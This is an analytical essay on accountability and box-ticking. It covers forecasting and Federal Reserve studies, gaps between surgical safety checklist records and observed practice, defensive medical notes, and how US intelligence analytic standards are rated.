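### Distrust and conformity

Patil and colleagues suspect that the experiments made process accountability look better than it is. Most participants held accountable for their process expected an interview about their thinking, which suggested that the researchers valued what they had to say. Those held accountable for outcomes often received only a bonus for good results. Some of the apparent benefit of explaining may therefore have come from feeling respected.

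Staff can easily conclude that managers impose a procedure because they don't trust staff to choose a sound one. Patil and colleagues cite research in which close monitoring made people less creative, less trustworthy and less willing to help their organisation beyond their formal duties. They think even small changes of wording could matter, such as "you will be required to explain" instead of "we ask that you explain".

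Some researchers argue that process accountability can lead to mindless conformity, because the standard procedure is the easiest to defend whether or not it works. Patil, Tetlock and Mellers (2017) tested this in *Accountability Systems and Group Norms* by having people decide when to follow a rule and when to depart from it. People under process accountability stuck to the rules too closely, while those under outcome accountability departed from them too often.

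Having to justify a choice can also distort it. Patil and colleagues describe research by Slaughter, Bagger and Li in which people making hiring decisions under process accountability were swayed by decoys. This is probably because a clearly inferior option provides an easy argument for a similar but better one. If a rubric rewards comparison with alternatives, a weak alternative could therefore mislead the memo's writers as well as its readers.

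Defenders of process accountability reply that standard procedures contain what an organisation has learned. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates compared outcome accountability to shouting "get a hit" at a baseball player, since it demands a result without advice on how to get it. Defenders also argue that a defensible procedure reduces stress by protecting people from blame for bad luck, and that people think more flexibly under less stress. Critics object to this same protection, which can calm someone facing an unpredictable task but also gives people less reason to notice when a procedure has stopped working.

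In a 2013 study by Tetlock, Vieider, Patil and Grant, managers who distrusted a group of workers tended to want to hold them accountable for outcomes rather than process, because they thought a good process was easier to fake than good results. Learning about cheating did little to make participants agree on how to prevent it. When told that teachers had tampered with test scores, liberals mostly blamed the pressure for results and wanted to judge teachers on process, while conservatives mostly blamed the teachers and wanted stricter outcome accountability. The two sides swapped positions when the cheats were company managers with targets for promoting minorities.

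Patil and colleagues hypothesize that employers can reduce conformity by explaining who benefits from a procedure and by giving staff a fair chance to argue for abandoning it. This is plausible, but they do not test it.

### A ten-month forecasting tournament

Most accountability experiments last a single session, so people have little chance to learn from their mistakes. In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) report a much longer one. In a forecasting tournament that ran from August 2014 to June 2015, 1,850 people estimated the probabilities of world events, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile. They could update their answers to each of the 137 questions until it closed. The researchers gave everyone 90 minutes of training in good practice, which included checking how often similar events had happened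 before. They then randomly assigned people to be held accountable for accuracy, for process or for both equally.

Process scores ran from 0 to 100. Half of each score came from four things software could count: forecasts per question, links per written justification, clicks on news stories and the number of written comments. The researchers chose these measures because they had been associated with accuracy in the three previous years. For the other half, trained forecasters from a separate group rated each justification on how useful it was and how well it applied the training. On average, about eleven people rated each justification.

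| What forecasters answered for | Error of the group's average forecast (Brier score) | How often readers changed their own forecast after seeing a justification |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.277 | 8.2% |
| Accuracy and process | 0.297 | 9.9% |
| Process | 0.330 | 10.6% |

A Brier score measures the squared error of a probability forecast. It runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2, and always answering 50% to yes-or-no questions gives 0.5. The process group wrote the most persuasive justifications but made the least accurate forecasts. Its justifications were still useful, since readers who changed their forecasts became more accurate 85% of the time, whichever group had written the justification. An evaluator who judged forecasters by how convincing they were would have ranked the three groups in reverse order of accuracy.

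The differences between individual forecasters were smaller. The process and accuracy groups did about equally well on early questions, but the accuracy group did better on later ones, a difference that a single-session experiment would probably have missed. Chang and colleagues think forecasters who were held accountable for accuracy felt freer to experiment and drop advice that wasn't working.

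In all three groups, forecasters who reported using the recommended practices were more accurate. Yet the process group, which had the strongest incentive to use them, was less accurate than the others. The practices may be associated with accuracy because people who care about the answer tend to adopt them. If so, a rubric that rewards what successful people do won't necessarily make others more accurate.

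Ritual compliance could explain the process group's worse forecasts, but so could displaced effort, if people spent time polishing their justifications instead of updating their forecasts. Differences in feedback could also explain them. Forecasters who answered for accuracy received a score whenever a question closed, while the process group learned the outcomes but got detailed accuracy scores only at the end of the season. Among people working alone, 86% of the accuracy group stayed to the end, compared with 78% of the process group, so the people who remained may also have differed.

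Chang and colleagues acknowledge that they tried only one version of each system, and that better guidelines or more detailed advice might have helped the process group. Some accountability may still be better than none. A group without accountability had a Brier score of 0.41, but those forecasters had no training and were not well matched with the others. Combining the two kinds of accountability looks like a reasonable compromise, since the group held to both was nearly as accurate as the accuracy group and nearly as persuasive as the process group.

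### When the Federal Reserve published its transcripts

A natural experiment at the US Federal Reserve shows how experienced professionals react when outsiders will be able to read their deliberations. The Federal Open Market Committee sets interest rates. Its staff taped its meetings to help write the minutes, and members generally believed the staff then erased the tapes. In October 1993, amid pressure from Congress, members learned that the staff had kept typed transcripts for years. The committee soon agreed to publish them after a five-year delay. Researchers can therefore compare how members talked before and after they knew the public would read their words.

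Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, looked for disagreement with the interest rates proposed by the chairman, Alan Greenspan. A member can object in discussion and still vote with the chairman, so they examined both what members said and how they voted. Members voiced less disagreement once they knew about the transcripts.

Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, found that publication brought both a gain and a loss. They used software to identify the topics members discussed during Greenspan's years as chairman, and compared newer members with more experienced ones. Publication should affect newer members more because they have more of their reputation left to build. The comparison also helps rule out the effects of changes that touched the whole committee, such as a shift in the economy.

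Each meeting includes a discussion of the economy, which members can prepare for, followed by a debate about policy. After 1993, newer members covered more topics in the economic discussion and cited more figures, which suggests better preparation. In the policy debate they covered fewer topics and sounded more like Greenspan. Prat's model of experts who want to look capable predicts this kind of conformity.

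Citing more figures could be a performance for future readers. As a partial check, Hansen and colleagues measured how far each member's choice of topics influenced what others talked about later. Newer members became more influential after 1993, which suggests that their preparation was useful to the committee and that the gain outweighed the loss. But greater influence over topics doesn't show that interest rate decisions improved, and a committee can take up a well-prepared point and still miss an objection that nobody dared to make.

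### Time to learn the rubric

Faking should be most advantageous when people know fixed criteria in detail and have enough time to find the easiest way to meet them, but few of these studies examined people in that position. Most laboratory experiments measured accuracy over an hour or so and left the evaluator's criteria vague. Federal Reserve members had years to adapt, but nobody scored them against a list of criteria.

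The forecasting tournament came closest. It lasted long enough, but Chang and colleagues told forecasters only in general terms how software calculated half of their score. A forecaster who knew the formula could have gained points by clicking on news stories without reading them.

Researchers could test this directly by giving the formula to a random half of the process group and running another season. If the forecasters who knew the formula had more clicks and links than those who didn't, but were no more accurate, that would be good evidence that they had learned to game the rubric.

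## Medical records compared with what clinicians did

Surgical teams are probably tempted to fake their safety checklists, because they know every item, go through the list before and after each operation, and managers usually see only the completed form. Researchers can watch or film the operation and compare the form with what the team did.

### The three stages of the surgical safety checklist

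The World Health Organization (WHO) introduced its surgical safety checklist in 2008. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) describes the checklist's 19 items, grouped into three stages.

Sign-in comes before the anaesthetic. At least a nurse and an anaesthetist confirm aloud who the patient is, which operation they have agreed to and whether the site is marked. They also check for allergies, a difficult airway and a risk of heavy bleeding, and make sure the pulse oximeter, which measures oxygen in the blood, is working.

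At the time-out, just before the first cut, everyone on the team gives their name and role, and the team confirms the patient, site and procedure again. The surgeon, anaesthetist and nurses each say what could go wrong. The team also checks that the patient has had any necessary antibiotics within the past hour and that the right scans are on display.

Sign-out comes before the patient leaves the room. A nurse confirms the name of the procedure, the counts of needles, sponges and instruments, the labels on any specimens and any problems with equipment. The surgeon, nurse and anaesthetist then discuss the patient's recovery.

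The requirement includes speaking aloud, because a surgeon who silently remembers an allergy has not told the anaesthetist. Some items also need more thought than others. Anyone can confirm a name, but asking what could go wrong is useful only if people think about the answer.

### Ticked boxes and observed checks

*Surgical safety checklist audits may be misleading!* (Brown, Bermingham and colleagues, 2021) found 100% compliance with the checklist in one hospital's patient notes, but 3.5% when observers watched operations. *Use of surgical safety checklists in Australian operating theatres* (Giles, Munn and colleagues, 2017) found a smaller gap across 11 hospitals. Trained observers saw teams complete an average of 27% of the checklist, while the medical records showed 86%. Teams nearly always confirmed the patient (99%) and the procedure (97%), but observers saw them address the instrument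 count in 56% of operations.

*Compliance and use of the World Health Organization checklist* (2013) covers 294 operations in five British hospitals, where the checklist is mandatory. Teams attempted a time-out in 87.4% of operations and a sign-out in only 8.8%. They communicated all the required information in 141 of the 257 time-outs, so fewer than half of all operations had a complete time-out. Depending on the hospital, teams attempted time-outs in 42% to 100% of operations.

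These percentages measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the hospitals. An average of items completed is usually much higher than the share of operations in which a team completed every item. For example, a team that completed each of 19 items 84% of the time, independently of the others, would complete the whole list in fewer than 4% of operations. Comparing records with observed practice within each hospital is more informative, and in both Australian studies the records looked far better than the practice.

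Observed figures are often low elsewhere too. *Compliance and Surgical Team Perceptions of WHO Surgical Safety Checklist*, a systematic review, includes 13 studies of compliance. In eight, teams started the checklist in more than 90% of operations, but completion varied widely and sign-out was the weakest stage. In one, by Sparks and colleagues, teams completed 85% of the checklist but only 54% of it accurately.

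### How much of the gap is false

When a box is ticked but no one observed the check, the record may be false, or staff may have done the check silently or at another time. *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?* (Møller, Sørensen and colleagues, 2025) shows how often this matters, using video of 45 gynaecological operations in one operating room at Copenhagen University Hospital between August and October 2021. The room had an OR Black Box, which records video, sound and equipment data.

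The hospital's version of the checklist has 28 items, which a nurse ticks on a computer. On the videos, the researchers counted an item as complete only if someone said it aloud at the right stage. By that standard, teams completed an average of 47% of the items, while an average of 89% were marked complete in the record.

| Item | Said at the right stage | Ticked in the record | What else the researchers found |
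|---|---|---|---|
| Patient's identity, at sign-in | 100% | 87% | The record understated what staff did |
| Pulse oximeter working | 2% | 80% | Staff made the check but did not announce it |
| Patient's position | 0% | 96% | When staff mentioned it, they usually did so before the anaesthetic |
| Instrument and sponge count | 42% of sign-outs | 100% of sign-outs | Staff counted aloud in every operation, but often too early |
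| Risk of heavy blood loss | 4% | 69% | No sign of a silent check |
| Team introductions | 7% | 96% | No sign of introductions at another time |

Across the 45 operations, the records contain 545 more ticks than items staff said aloud at the right stage, or about twelve per operation. Staff checked the oximeter, the patient's position, the sponge count and the anaesthetic machine without saying so, so silent or badly timed checks probably explain many of the extra ticks for these items. The four items account for 135 of the 545, about a quarter. Some of the rest may also reflect real checks, because staff sometimes went through sign-in items before the patient arrived.

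Other ticks are harder to explain. The records show a sign-out in 42 operations, but the video shows one in only 36, so at least six records describe a stage that did not take place at the required time. Ticks for introductions are also hard to explain, because introductions have to be spoken, although a team might have made them before the patient came in.

The pattern of ticks also suggests that nurses often did not record items one by one. In 31 of the 45 records, 12 of the 15 sign-in items were ticked every time. In the other 14, nurses always ticked the patient's identity, the procedure and the site, but never ticked five other items, including the risk of blood loss and the check of the anaesthetic machine. Ticking each item on hearing it would have produced a more scattered pattern. More likely, some nurses filled in the whole stage and others left out the anaesthetists' part.

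A badly timed check can be a real failure even if whoever recorded it didn't mean to deceive. A sponge count done well before the surgeon closes the wound doesn't rule out a sponge going missing afterwards. The box for the count has no space for the time, so a reader can't tell whether the count was early or late.

### Why staff tick boxes for checks they skipped

Gagliardi, Straus and colleagues (2014), in *Multiple Interacting Factors Influence Adherence, and Outcomes Associated with Surgical Safety Checklists*, interviewed 51 nurses, surgeons and anaesthetists in Canada in 2011. Several said colleagues marked the checklist complete when it wasn't. One surgeon in Ontario said nurses tend to mark it complete because otherwise a manager will ask why the operation went ahead. Another surgeon said a checklist counted as complete if the team had done some part of it.

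In Copenhagen, only nurses can tick the boxes, but many items require a surgeon or anaesthetist to speak. A nurse who leaves a box empty is effectively reporting a more senior colleague and may have to justify doing so, while ticking it takes a second and usually has no consequences. Turley and Brindle (2026) point out in *Mining the Gap* that in administrative audits, the person who reports compliance is also a member of the team and may be under pressure to report good results.

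However, not all inaccurate records come from pressure. Operating room staff in three New Zealand hospitals rated their teams' use of the checklist more generously than outside observers did, even though the ratings were for research. People may sincerely remember a rushed check as a proper one.

The interviews are weak evidence of how common this is. Gagliardi and colleagues interviewed fewer than one in ten of the people they invited, and those with complaints about the checklist may have been more eager to take part.

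### Items read aloud without attention

Comparing records with observation catches false records, but not a team that reads every item aloud while nobody listens. An observer who counts spoken items would record full compliance. One surgeon told Gagliardi and colleagues that many people were "just going through the motions", and detecting that requires measuring attention separately.

The British observers saw the whole team present in 77.4% of time-outs and active participation in 72.8%. They saw active participation in only 15% of time-outs at one hospital and in 93% at another.

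Møller and colleagues measured attention by the share of people in the room who had paused other work, such as opening instruments, putting on gloves or using a phone. The average was 86% at sign-in, 77% at time-out and 66% at sign-out. The sign-in figure is probably too high, because people came and went during that stage and the researchers counted only at the moment someone confirmed the patient's identity. Half of the time-outs took 42 seconds or less, which leaves little time to discuss what might go wrong.

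Teams that paid more attention did not reliably complete more items. Attention and completion were clearly associated only at sign-out, though with 45 operations the researchers could easily have missed other associations. Still, a high item count doesn't necessarily mean people were listening. Rewarding the count could reduce attention, because a team can complete more items by reading faster.

Turley and Brindle discuss CheckPOINT, a tool observers use to rate a team from 1 to 7 on checklist items, communication, attitude and engagement. Rennie and colleagues used it to score recordings of 212 blood vessel procedures in Belgium and again found that reported compliance was higher than observed compliance. The two raters agreed well, so judgments about engagement need not be arbitrary.

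A pause is an imperfect sign of attention, because staff can stop without listening, and an anaesthetist can listen carefully while adjusting a drip. Even when everyone listens, the answers may have no chance of changing what the team does. For example, a nurse might report that a piece of equipment is missing and the surgeon might start anyway. Independent observers can tell whether an answer would change anything only if something goes wrong during an operation they are watching.

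### Raising observed compliance

Brown and colleagues raised observed compliance at the Adelaide hospital from 3.5% to 63%. They replaced the paper form with a reusable laminated one, ran an education and publicity campaign for all the professions involved, coached particular staff and changed the process in response to complaints and suggestions. Observers carried out five audits during this work. The notes already showed 100% compliance, so an audit of them would not have detected the improvement.

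The changes were made together, so the project can't show which of them helped. The increase also doesn't show that teams were thinking harder about the items. But staff said that the new process fitted easily into their work and that they felt it made patients safer. If the old checklist was hard to fit into an operation, staff may have made some of the false records to cope with a bad form.

A second project had even higher figures. *Writing's on the wall* (Cushley, Knight and colleagues, 2021) describes a British hospital trust that put a new checklist on the operating room wall. At a later audit, compliance was 99% for sign-in and 100% for time-out, and the whole team was engaged every time. Everyone can see a list on the wall, so a skipped item is more obvious than it would be on a nurse's screen. However, a score of 100% for engagement suggests that the measure may not have been very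 demanding.

Improvements may also fade. The systematic review describes a study by Böhmer and colleagues in which staff reported much better cooperation and communication three months after the checklist was introduced, but the improvement had disappeared by 24 months. A hospital that checks its practice only during a campaign will probably overestimate how well staff use the checklist afterwards.

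### Deaths before and after the checklist

A checklist can still save lives even when its use is partly ritual. Suppose a team forgets antibiotics in 5% of operations but catches one in five of those lapses by reading the list half-heartedly. Then 1% of patients get antibiotics they would otherwise have missed, for less than a minute's work per operation. The checklist does harm only if it takes time from something more useful or if people rely on false ticks. For example, a surgeon who trusts a false tick for antibiotics may be less likely to ask about them.

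The study that made the checklist famous supports this reply up to a point. Haynes and colleagues introduced the checklist at eight hospitals, from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania, and tracked six safety measures, such as giving antibiotics on time and counting sponges. Teams completed all six for 34.2% of patients before the checklist and 56.7% afterwards. The death rate fell by nearly half, even though more than two-fifths of patients still missed at least one measure.

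A much larger study in Ontario found almost no change after hospitals adopted surgical safety checklists. From July 2010, the province required hospitals to report publicly how often they used one. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared three months of operations before each hospital adopted a checklist with three months afterwards.

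| | Haynes and colleagues | Urbach and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 8 | 101 |
| Patients or procedures before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 | 109,341 and 106,370 |
| Deaths before and after | 1.5% and 0.8% | 0.71% and 0.65% |
| Complications before and after | 11.0% and 7.0% | 3.86% and 3.82% |
| Share of outpatient operations before | 9.9% | 61.0% |

The checklist may still have had some effect in Ontario. The odds of death were 9% lower after adoption, with a 95% confidence interval from 20% lower to 3% higher. If the drop from 0.71% to 0.65% was real, it meant about 64 fewer deaths among the 106,370 later procedures. But the interval rules out a fall of nearly half. It also rules out the one-third fall, from 0.9% to 0.6%, that Haynes and colleagues saw at their four hospitals in high-income countries, though that fall could itself have been due to chance.

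Ontario's patients were at lower risk, since most went home the same day. This can't explain the whole difference, because the death rate among inpatients fell only from 1.71% to 1.58%, a change that could also be due to chance. Both studies compare periods before and after adoption without randomly assigning hospitals, so other changes in care could have affected either result. Each hospital in the WHO study also had unusual support (a local leader, management backing and information about its own weaknesses), which may explain some of the improvement.

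Many defenders of the checklist blame poor use in Ontario. In 2013, almost all of the province's large community hospitals reported compliance of 99% or 100%. Lucian Leape of the Harvard School of Public Health doubted such figures in an editorial on the study. The Hospitalist summarises his editorial under the headline *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*. His doubt is reasonable, given what observers found in Australia and Denmark. Gagliardi and colleagues, including Urbach, interviewed 51 people in 2011, 17 of whom worked in Ontario.

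Other criticisms of the study are weaker. Møller and colleagues repeat the complaints that most Ontario hospitals used an unmodified WHO checklist and gave staff no formal training. Urbach and colleagues report that, of the 92 hospitals that supplied their checklist, only 4 used the WHO version and 79 used a Canadian one, and that 97 of the 101 hospitals had a special programme or training to introduce it. The programmes may have been limited, but "no training" is too strong. The argument continued in an exchange of letters that included four of the researchers behind the WHO study (Robblee, Weiser and colleagues, 2014, *Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*).

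Poor use is a convenient explanation because it lets people credit the checklist when deaths fall and blame staff for faking it when they don't. Researchers could test this explanation only by measuring use independently of the records and comparing it with deaths. Even then, teams that use the checklist carefully are probably careful about other things, so their patients might do better anyway.

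The same problem affects the evidence from South Carolina, where hospitals could choose whether to join a five-year checklist programme. Infection Control Today reports 22% fewer deaths after surgery in the hospitals that completed it, but these hospitals may have been better managed than those that dropped out or never joined. The result is also consistent with willing staff using a checklist properly and unwilling staff just ticking the boxes.

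Ontario's published compliance rates were nearly useless for choosing a hospital, whichever side is right about deaths, because almost every large hospital had the same score. Similarly, when the threshold in Spence's example is low, everyone gets the education, so it doesn't distinguish one person from another. The province could have learned more by sending observers to a small random sample of operations.

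### Notes written for a lawyer or an auditor

Most medical records consist of notes in which a clinician describes the patient, the findings and the plan, rather than a checklist's fixed set of boxes. Clinicians write these notes partly for the next person who treats the patient and partly for lawyers and auditors who may read them years later. Writing notes to withstand a lawsuit or an audit is called defensive documentation. A nurse who ticks a box to avoid a manager's question is doing the same thing on a smaller scale.

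Writing defensively is often rational. Suppose it takes a doctor half a minute, worth £1, to record a warning about a rare side effect. If one in 10,000 such consultations leads to a claim, and the record then saves an average of £20,000, the expected saving is £2 and the doctor should record the warning. If only one in 50,000 leads to a claim, the expected saving is 40p and recording it isn't worth the time.

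An extra precautionary sentence benefits the doctor who writes it, but much of the burden falls on other people. Each sentence does little harm by itself, and nobody gets sued for including one, but a colleague called to the patient at night has to read past all of them to find the sentence that matters.

Defensive notes can be accurate and useful. A doctor who writes down why a blood clot is unlikely may realize that it isn't so unlikely. A good account of the reasoning also protects a doctor whose sensible decision turned out badly by chance. Defensive notes become a problem when a sentence protects the doctor whether or not it describes something that happened.

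### Templates, copied text and billing rules

Electronic records make it easy to document examinations that never happened. A template can insert a full set of normal examination findings with one click, and the doctor then corrects whatever doesn't apply. A doctor who forgets to delete a finding can therefore create a false record without writing a false statement. For example, the note may list normal findings for both the heart and the abdomen when the doctor examined only the heart.

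Doctors also copy yesterday's note and edit it. This is sensible for things that rarely change, such as past operations, because retyping them would introduce new mistakes. But a copied assessment may describe a patient who has since got worse. Software can measure how much of a note repeats earlier ones, but that percentage doesn't show whether the doctor rechecked the old text and left it alone or never read it, since the wording is the same either way.

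With a template, even a warning that saves only 40p is worth including, so it goes into the notes whether or not the patient heard it. A lawyer who finds the same wording in hundreds of other notes can then argue that it doesn't prove the patient was warned.

Billing rules in the United States used to reward this kind of text directly. The fee for an office visit depended partly on how many elements of the patient's history and physical examination the note contained, and a template could meet most of these criteria. Since January 2021, clinicians have instead chosen the billing level based on the complexity of their medical decisions or the total time they spent on the visit that day.

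The change removed one reason for long notes, but notes can stay long for other reasons. Doctors still have to think about lawsuits, and old templates keep producing the same text until somebody rewrites them. Deleting a paragraph also takes effort and carries a small legal risk, while leaving it in takes no effort.

The new criteria also have weaknesses. The complexity of a decision depends on the patient's problems, the information the clinician reviewed and the risks of treatment, which are more closely related to deliberation than a count of body parts examined. But a clinician can still list a problem that played no part in the visit, or mention a test result that didn't affect the decision. Large exaggerations of time are easier to detect because the daily total becomes implausible, but an extra five minutes per visit would be difficult to detect.

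### When software writes the note

Some clinicians now use software that listens to a consultation and drafts the note, so a long, polished note no longer shows even that somebody spent time on it.

The note may still become better evidence of what people said. A doctor who writes notes at the end of the day can misremember a conversation or record a warning they never gave. Software that writes the note from audio has no motive to protect the doctor, although it can mishear or add things nobody said. If the hospital keeps the recording, an auditor can check the note against it, as the researchers in Copenhagen checked the ticks against the video.

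In most of the Copenhagen operations, software that ticked only what it heard would have left the introductions blank, probably rightly. But it would also have missed the oximeter checks that staff made silently. Staff who lost credit for silent checks would soon learn to announce them, which would help in an operating room, where colleagues need the information. In an office visit, though, a doctor might start saying "lungs clear" only to get it recorded, ticking the box by voice instead of by keyboard.

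Electronic forms don't necessarily make people talk less. In the Belgian recordings, according to Turley and Brindle, teams with an electronic checklist completed fewer items than teams with a paper one, but their communication, attitude and engagement were not significantly different. Judged only on completed items, the electronic version would have looked simply worse. Those teams filled in the checklists themselves, however, and software that fills them in automatically could affect attention differently.

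When software drafts the note, the doctor also loses the chance to notice a mistake while writing it. A doctor who approves a fluent draft has less reason to look for mistakes, and an electronic signature doesn't show whether the doctor read the draft. But a doctor who isn't typing during the visit can pay more attention to the patient. Whether care improves depends on which effect is larger, and the note looks equally thorough either way.

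Details that someone can check elsewhere remain useful as evidence, like the leasing company's quotation in the scanner case. If a note says that the doctor stopped a drug because a blood test showed kidney damage, an auditor can compare the note with the laboratory's and pharmacy's records.

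## Analytic standards in intelligence work

No one can directly observe whether an intelligence analyst weighed two explanations of a troop movement, so American intelligence agencies grade the written report. They have shared a set of standards for doing this since 2007.

### From two failures to a directive

American intelligence agencies failed to foresee the attacks of 11 September 2001. In October 2002 they misjudged Iraq's weapons of mass destruction in a National Intelligence Estimate, a joint assessment for senior officials. Duffield writes in *Analytic Standards in the Context of Military Intelligence* that the commission on the Iraq failure blamed a lack of rigour on the absence of common standards for analysis. The commission added that earlier reports had pointed out the same gap, with little effect.

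In 2004 Congress passed a law that called for standards of analytic tradecraft, meaning the methods analysts use to reach and present a judgment, and for someone to check reports against them. The job went to the new Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which issued Intelligence Community Directive 203 in 2007 and replaced it in 2015. The text on its website is still ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), with two technical amendments that leave the standards unchanged. One, from December 2022, concerns the ombuds, an official who hears complaints about bias and political pressure, and the other requires annual training.

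The directive now requires analysts to describe weak sources, but a description does little good if the reader has already decided, as an exchange before the Iraq war shows. Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman (2018), in *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman*, retell the story of Curve Ball, arguably the most important source for the claim that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories. The only American intelligence official who had met him warned the CIA that he might not be credible. The deputy chief of the CIA's Iraqi Task Force replied that the war would happen whatever Curve Ball had said, but that "we owe somebody a sentence or two of warning". That warning would not have changed the decision to go to war.

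### The nine standards and the rating scale

The directive says analysis must be objective, politically independent, timely and based on all available sources. It must also meet nine tradecraft standards.

| Standard | What the analyst should do |
|---|---|
| 1. Sources | Describe the quality and credibility of sources, data and methods |
| 2. Uncertainty | Give the likelihood of major judgments and explain the doubts about them |
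| 3. Distinctions | Keep intelligence separate from assumptions and judgments |
| 4. Alternatives | Identify and assess other plausible hypotheses |
| 5. Relevance | Address the reader's concerns and the implications for them |
| 6. Argument | Put the main message first and support it with evidence and coherent reasoning |
| 7. Change | Explain how the judgments differ from earlier reports or agree with them |
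| 8. Accuracy | Make the most accurate judgments the information allows, and state them clearly |
| 9. Visuals | Use charts, maps and images where they help |

Some of the directive's requirements are exact. "Likely" must mean a probability of 55% to 80%, and "unlikely" must mean 20% to 45%. Other requirements depend on the rater's opinion of what is plausible or coherent. The directive warns against boilerplate only under the seventh standard, where it tells analysts to explain how new information or different reasoning led to their judgments.

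Each agency has to evaluate its own reports against the standards and send ODNI an annual account. ODNI also reviews reports from across the agencies, using detailed guidance to rate them poor, fair, good or excellent on most standards. According to Marcoci and colleagues, two evaluators rate a report independently and discuss their ratings, and a third checks the result.

The labels for accuracy are "unclear", "conditioned" and "unconditioned". They appear to describe how definitely the analyst states a judgment, so an evaluator can apply them before anyone knows whether the judgment was right. A report could therefore get the top rating for accuracy and turn out to be wrong.

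### Two ways to write an alternative

Under the fourth standard, analysts should "identify and assess plausible alternative hypotheses". They should discuss matters such as the assumptions behind each alternative and its likelihood, and name "indicators that, if detected, would affect the likelihood of identified alternatives". A report needs all of this, not just a mention of a second explanation, to deserve a high rating.

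Suppose an invented country moves three brigades to its border in April, and an analyst judges that it will probably attack. A boilerplate alternative might read:

> Alternatively, the deployment may be an exercise. We judge this unlikely but cannot rule it out.

The analyst could paste these sentences into a report on almost any army. A hurried rater might give them some credit because they contain an alternative and a likelihood, but they don't help anyone find out which explanation is right.

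A more useful version might read:

> Alternatively, the deployment may be an exercise (about 30%). The army has trained in this district every spring since 2021, though never with three brigades. It would probably need field hospitals at the border for an attack but not for an exercise. If none have arrived by 1 May, an exercise becomes the more likely explanation.

Suppose armies move field hospitals forward before 80% of attacks but for only 10% of exercises. If no hospitals arrive, the probability of an exercise rises from 30% to:

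(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.66

If hospitals do arrive, the probability of an exercise falls to about 5%. Their absence would move an exercise from "unlikely" to "likely" in the directive's vocabulary. The people who task satellites also now know to look for hospitals.

An analyst who had already decided that an attack was coming could also write the better version and then ignore whether the hospitals appear. But if none have appeared by May and the next report still predicts an attack, a reader can ask why, and the analyst has to explain under the seventh standard. The analyst could avoid having to explain by choosing an indicator that nobody will ever observe, such as a private conversation between two generals. A rater would need to know the subject well to notice. Checking an alternative properly can take nearly as much work as writing it, while a rater can confirm that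 the paragraph exists in a few seconds.

### Three assumptions, two tested

Marcoci and colleagues argue that the case for the directive rests on three assumptions: that different people can apply the standards consistently, that the standards capture good reasoning, and that good reasoning leads to accurate judgments. Their two experiments on how people rate reports tested the first two assumptions but not the third.

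The raters were postgraduate students in London who had used marking schemes in education but had no background in intelligence. They rated answers to invented intelligence problems that came with all the information needed to solve them. They used a simplified version of ODNI's scale, which left out the seventh standard because there were no earlier reports to compare. In the first experiment, students spent about half an hour reading the scale and then rated one or two reports each. In the second, new students also spent 45 minutes in groups of two or three, agreeing on ratings for a practice report.

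The researchers totalled the ratings in two ways. One gave every standard the same weight. The other set minimum ratings for each overall grade and gave evidence and reasoning more weight than communication. The researchers measured agreement with a statistic on which 1 is perfect, below 0.40 is poor and above 0.60 is good.

| | Without practice | With practice |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 41 | 36 |
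| Reports | 27 | 13 |
| Agreement, equal weights | 0.29 | 0.61 |
| Agreement, minimum ratings | About 0 | 0.49 |
| Correlation with expert ratings, equal weights | 0.29 | 0.61 |
| Correlation with expert ratings, minimum ratings | 0.26 | 0.51 |

Marcoci and colleagues call the picture "cautiously optimistic", since 45 minutes of practice seemed to make the ratings much more consistent and bring them closer to the experts' opinions. They add that ODNI's evaluators have far more training than that.

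Part of the improvement may not be real. The 13 reports in the second experiment were those that had caused the most disagreement in the first, so agreement would probably have risen somewhat by chance. Students who had practised together also rated the same report afterwards, and they may have agreed because they had just worked out a reading of the scale that another group might not have shared. The samples were also small, and the 95% confidence interval for the figure of 0.61 runs from below zero to 0.89. Practice did little to reduce disagreement about sources, logic and accuracy.

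The evidence on good reasoning is also indirect. The experts belonged to the team developing the online platform where people had written the reports, and the researchers treated the experts' average opinion as the true quality of the reasoning. The students' ratings came closer to that average after practice, but both groups judged only finished texts.

### What the raters complained about

A larger experiment gives a better estimate of consistency. Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues (2019), in *Better Together*, trained 15 people with research experience in the humanities for two hours and had each rate the same 64 reports over four days. Agreement was 0.37 for a single rater, 0.61 for an average of three and 0.90 for an average of all fifteen. Dropping the standard on visuals raised the figure for three raters to 0.76, almost as much as doubling the number of raters would. The researchers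 recommend at least three raters for each report.

Consistent ratings can still measure the wrong thing. Raters will easily agree on whether a report has a heading for alternatives, but may agree less the more closely they read the text under it. In interviews afterwards, one of the raters' main complaints was that the scale encouraged "box-ticking" because its criteria were about whether features were present. One rater said it "rewarded just putting headings and separating information". Another recalled a report that scored highly because it had a clear message, although it didn't answer the question.

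Some raters also thought the scale punished effort. One pointed out that an analyst who stated a probability without explaining it could get "fair", while one who explained it badly would lose marks. Under such a rule, an analyst who isn't sure of an explanation scores higher by leaving it out.

These comments are direct evidence that the scale can reward empty compliance. However, they come from newcomers who graded answers to invented problems, and don't show how often working analysts write boilerplate. Practitioners have made broader complaints with less support. An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, warns that tradecraft could become a "performative, backward-looking bureaucratic exercise", but gives no examples. The directive's own warning suggests that its drafters had seen or expected boilerplate, but doesn't show how common it is.

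Researchers with security clearance could measure this by taking a random sample of old reports and counting the alternatives that name an observable indicator. They could then check whether later reports on the same subject mention those indicators again. An indicator that never reappears probably had little influence on anyone's judgment.

### Critics and defenders

Some critics think the directive addresses the wrong problem. Marcoci and colleagues describe the argument of John Gentry, one of the directive's strongest opponents, who lists six ways a state can fail to produce or use intelligence. Only two concern analysis, and he argues that neither explains 9/11. He would rather change how agencies are managed, give them reasons to cooperate and tell policymakers more plainly what intelligence can't do. But he also reports that most of the officials he interviewed, especially younger analysts,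 liked the directive.

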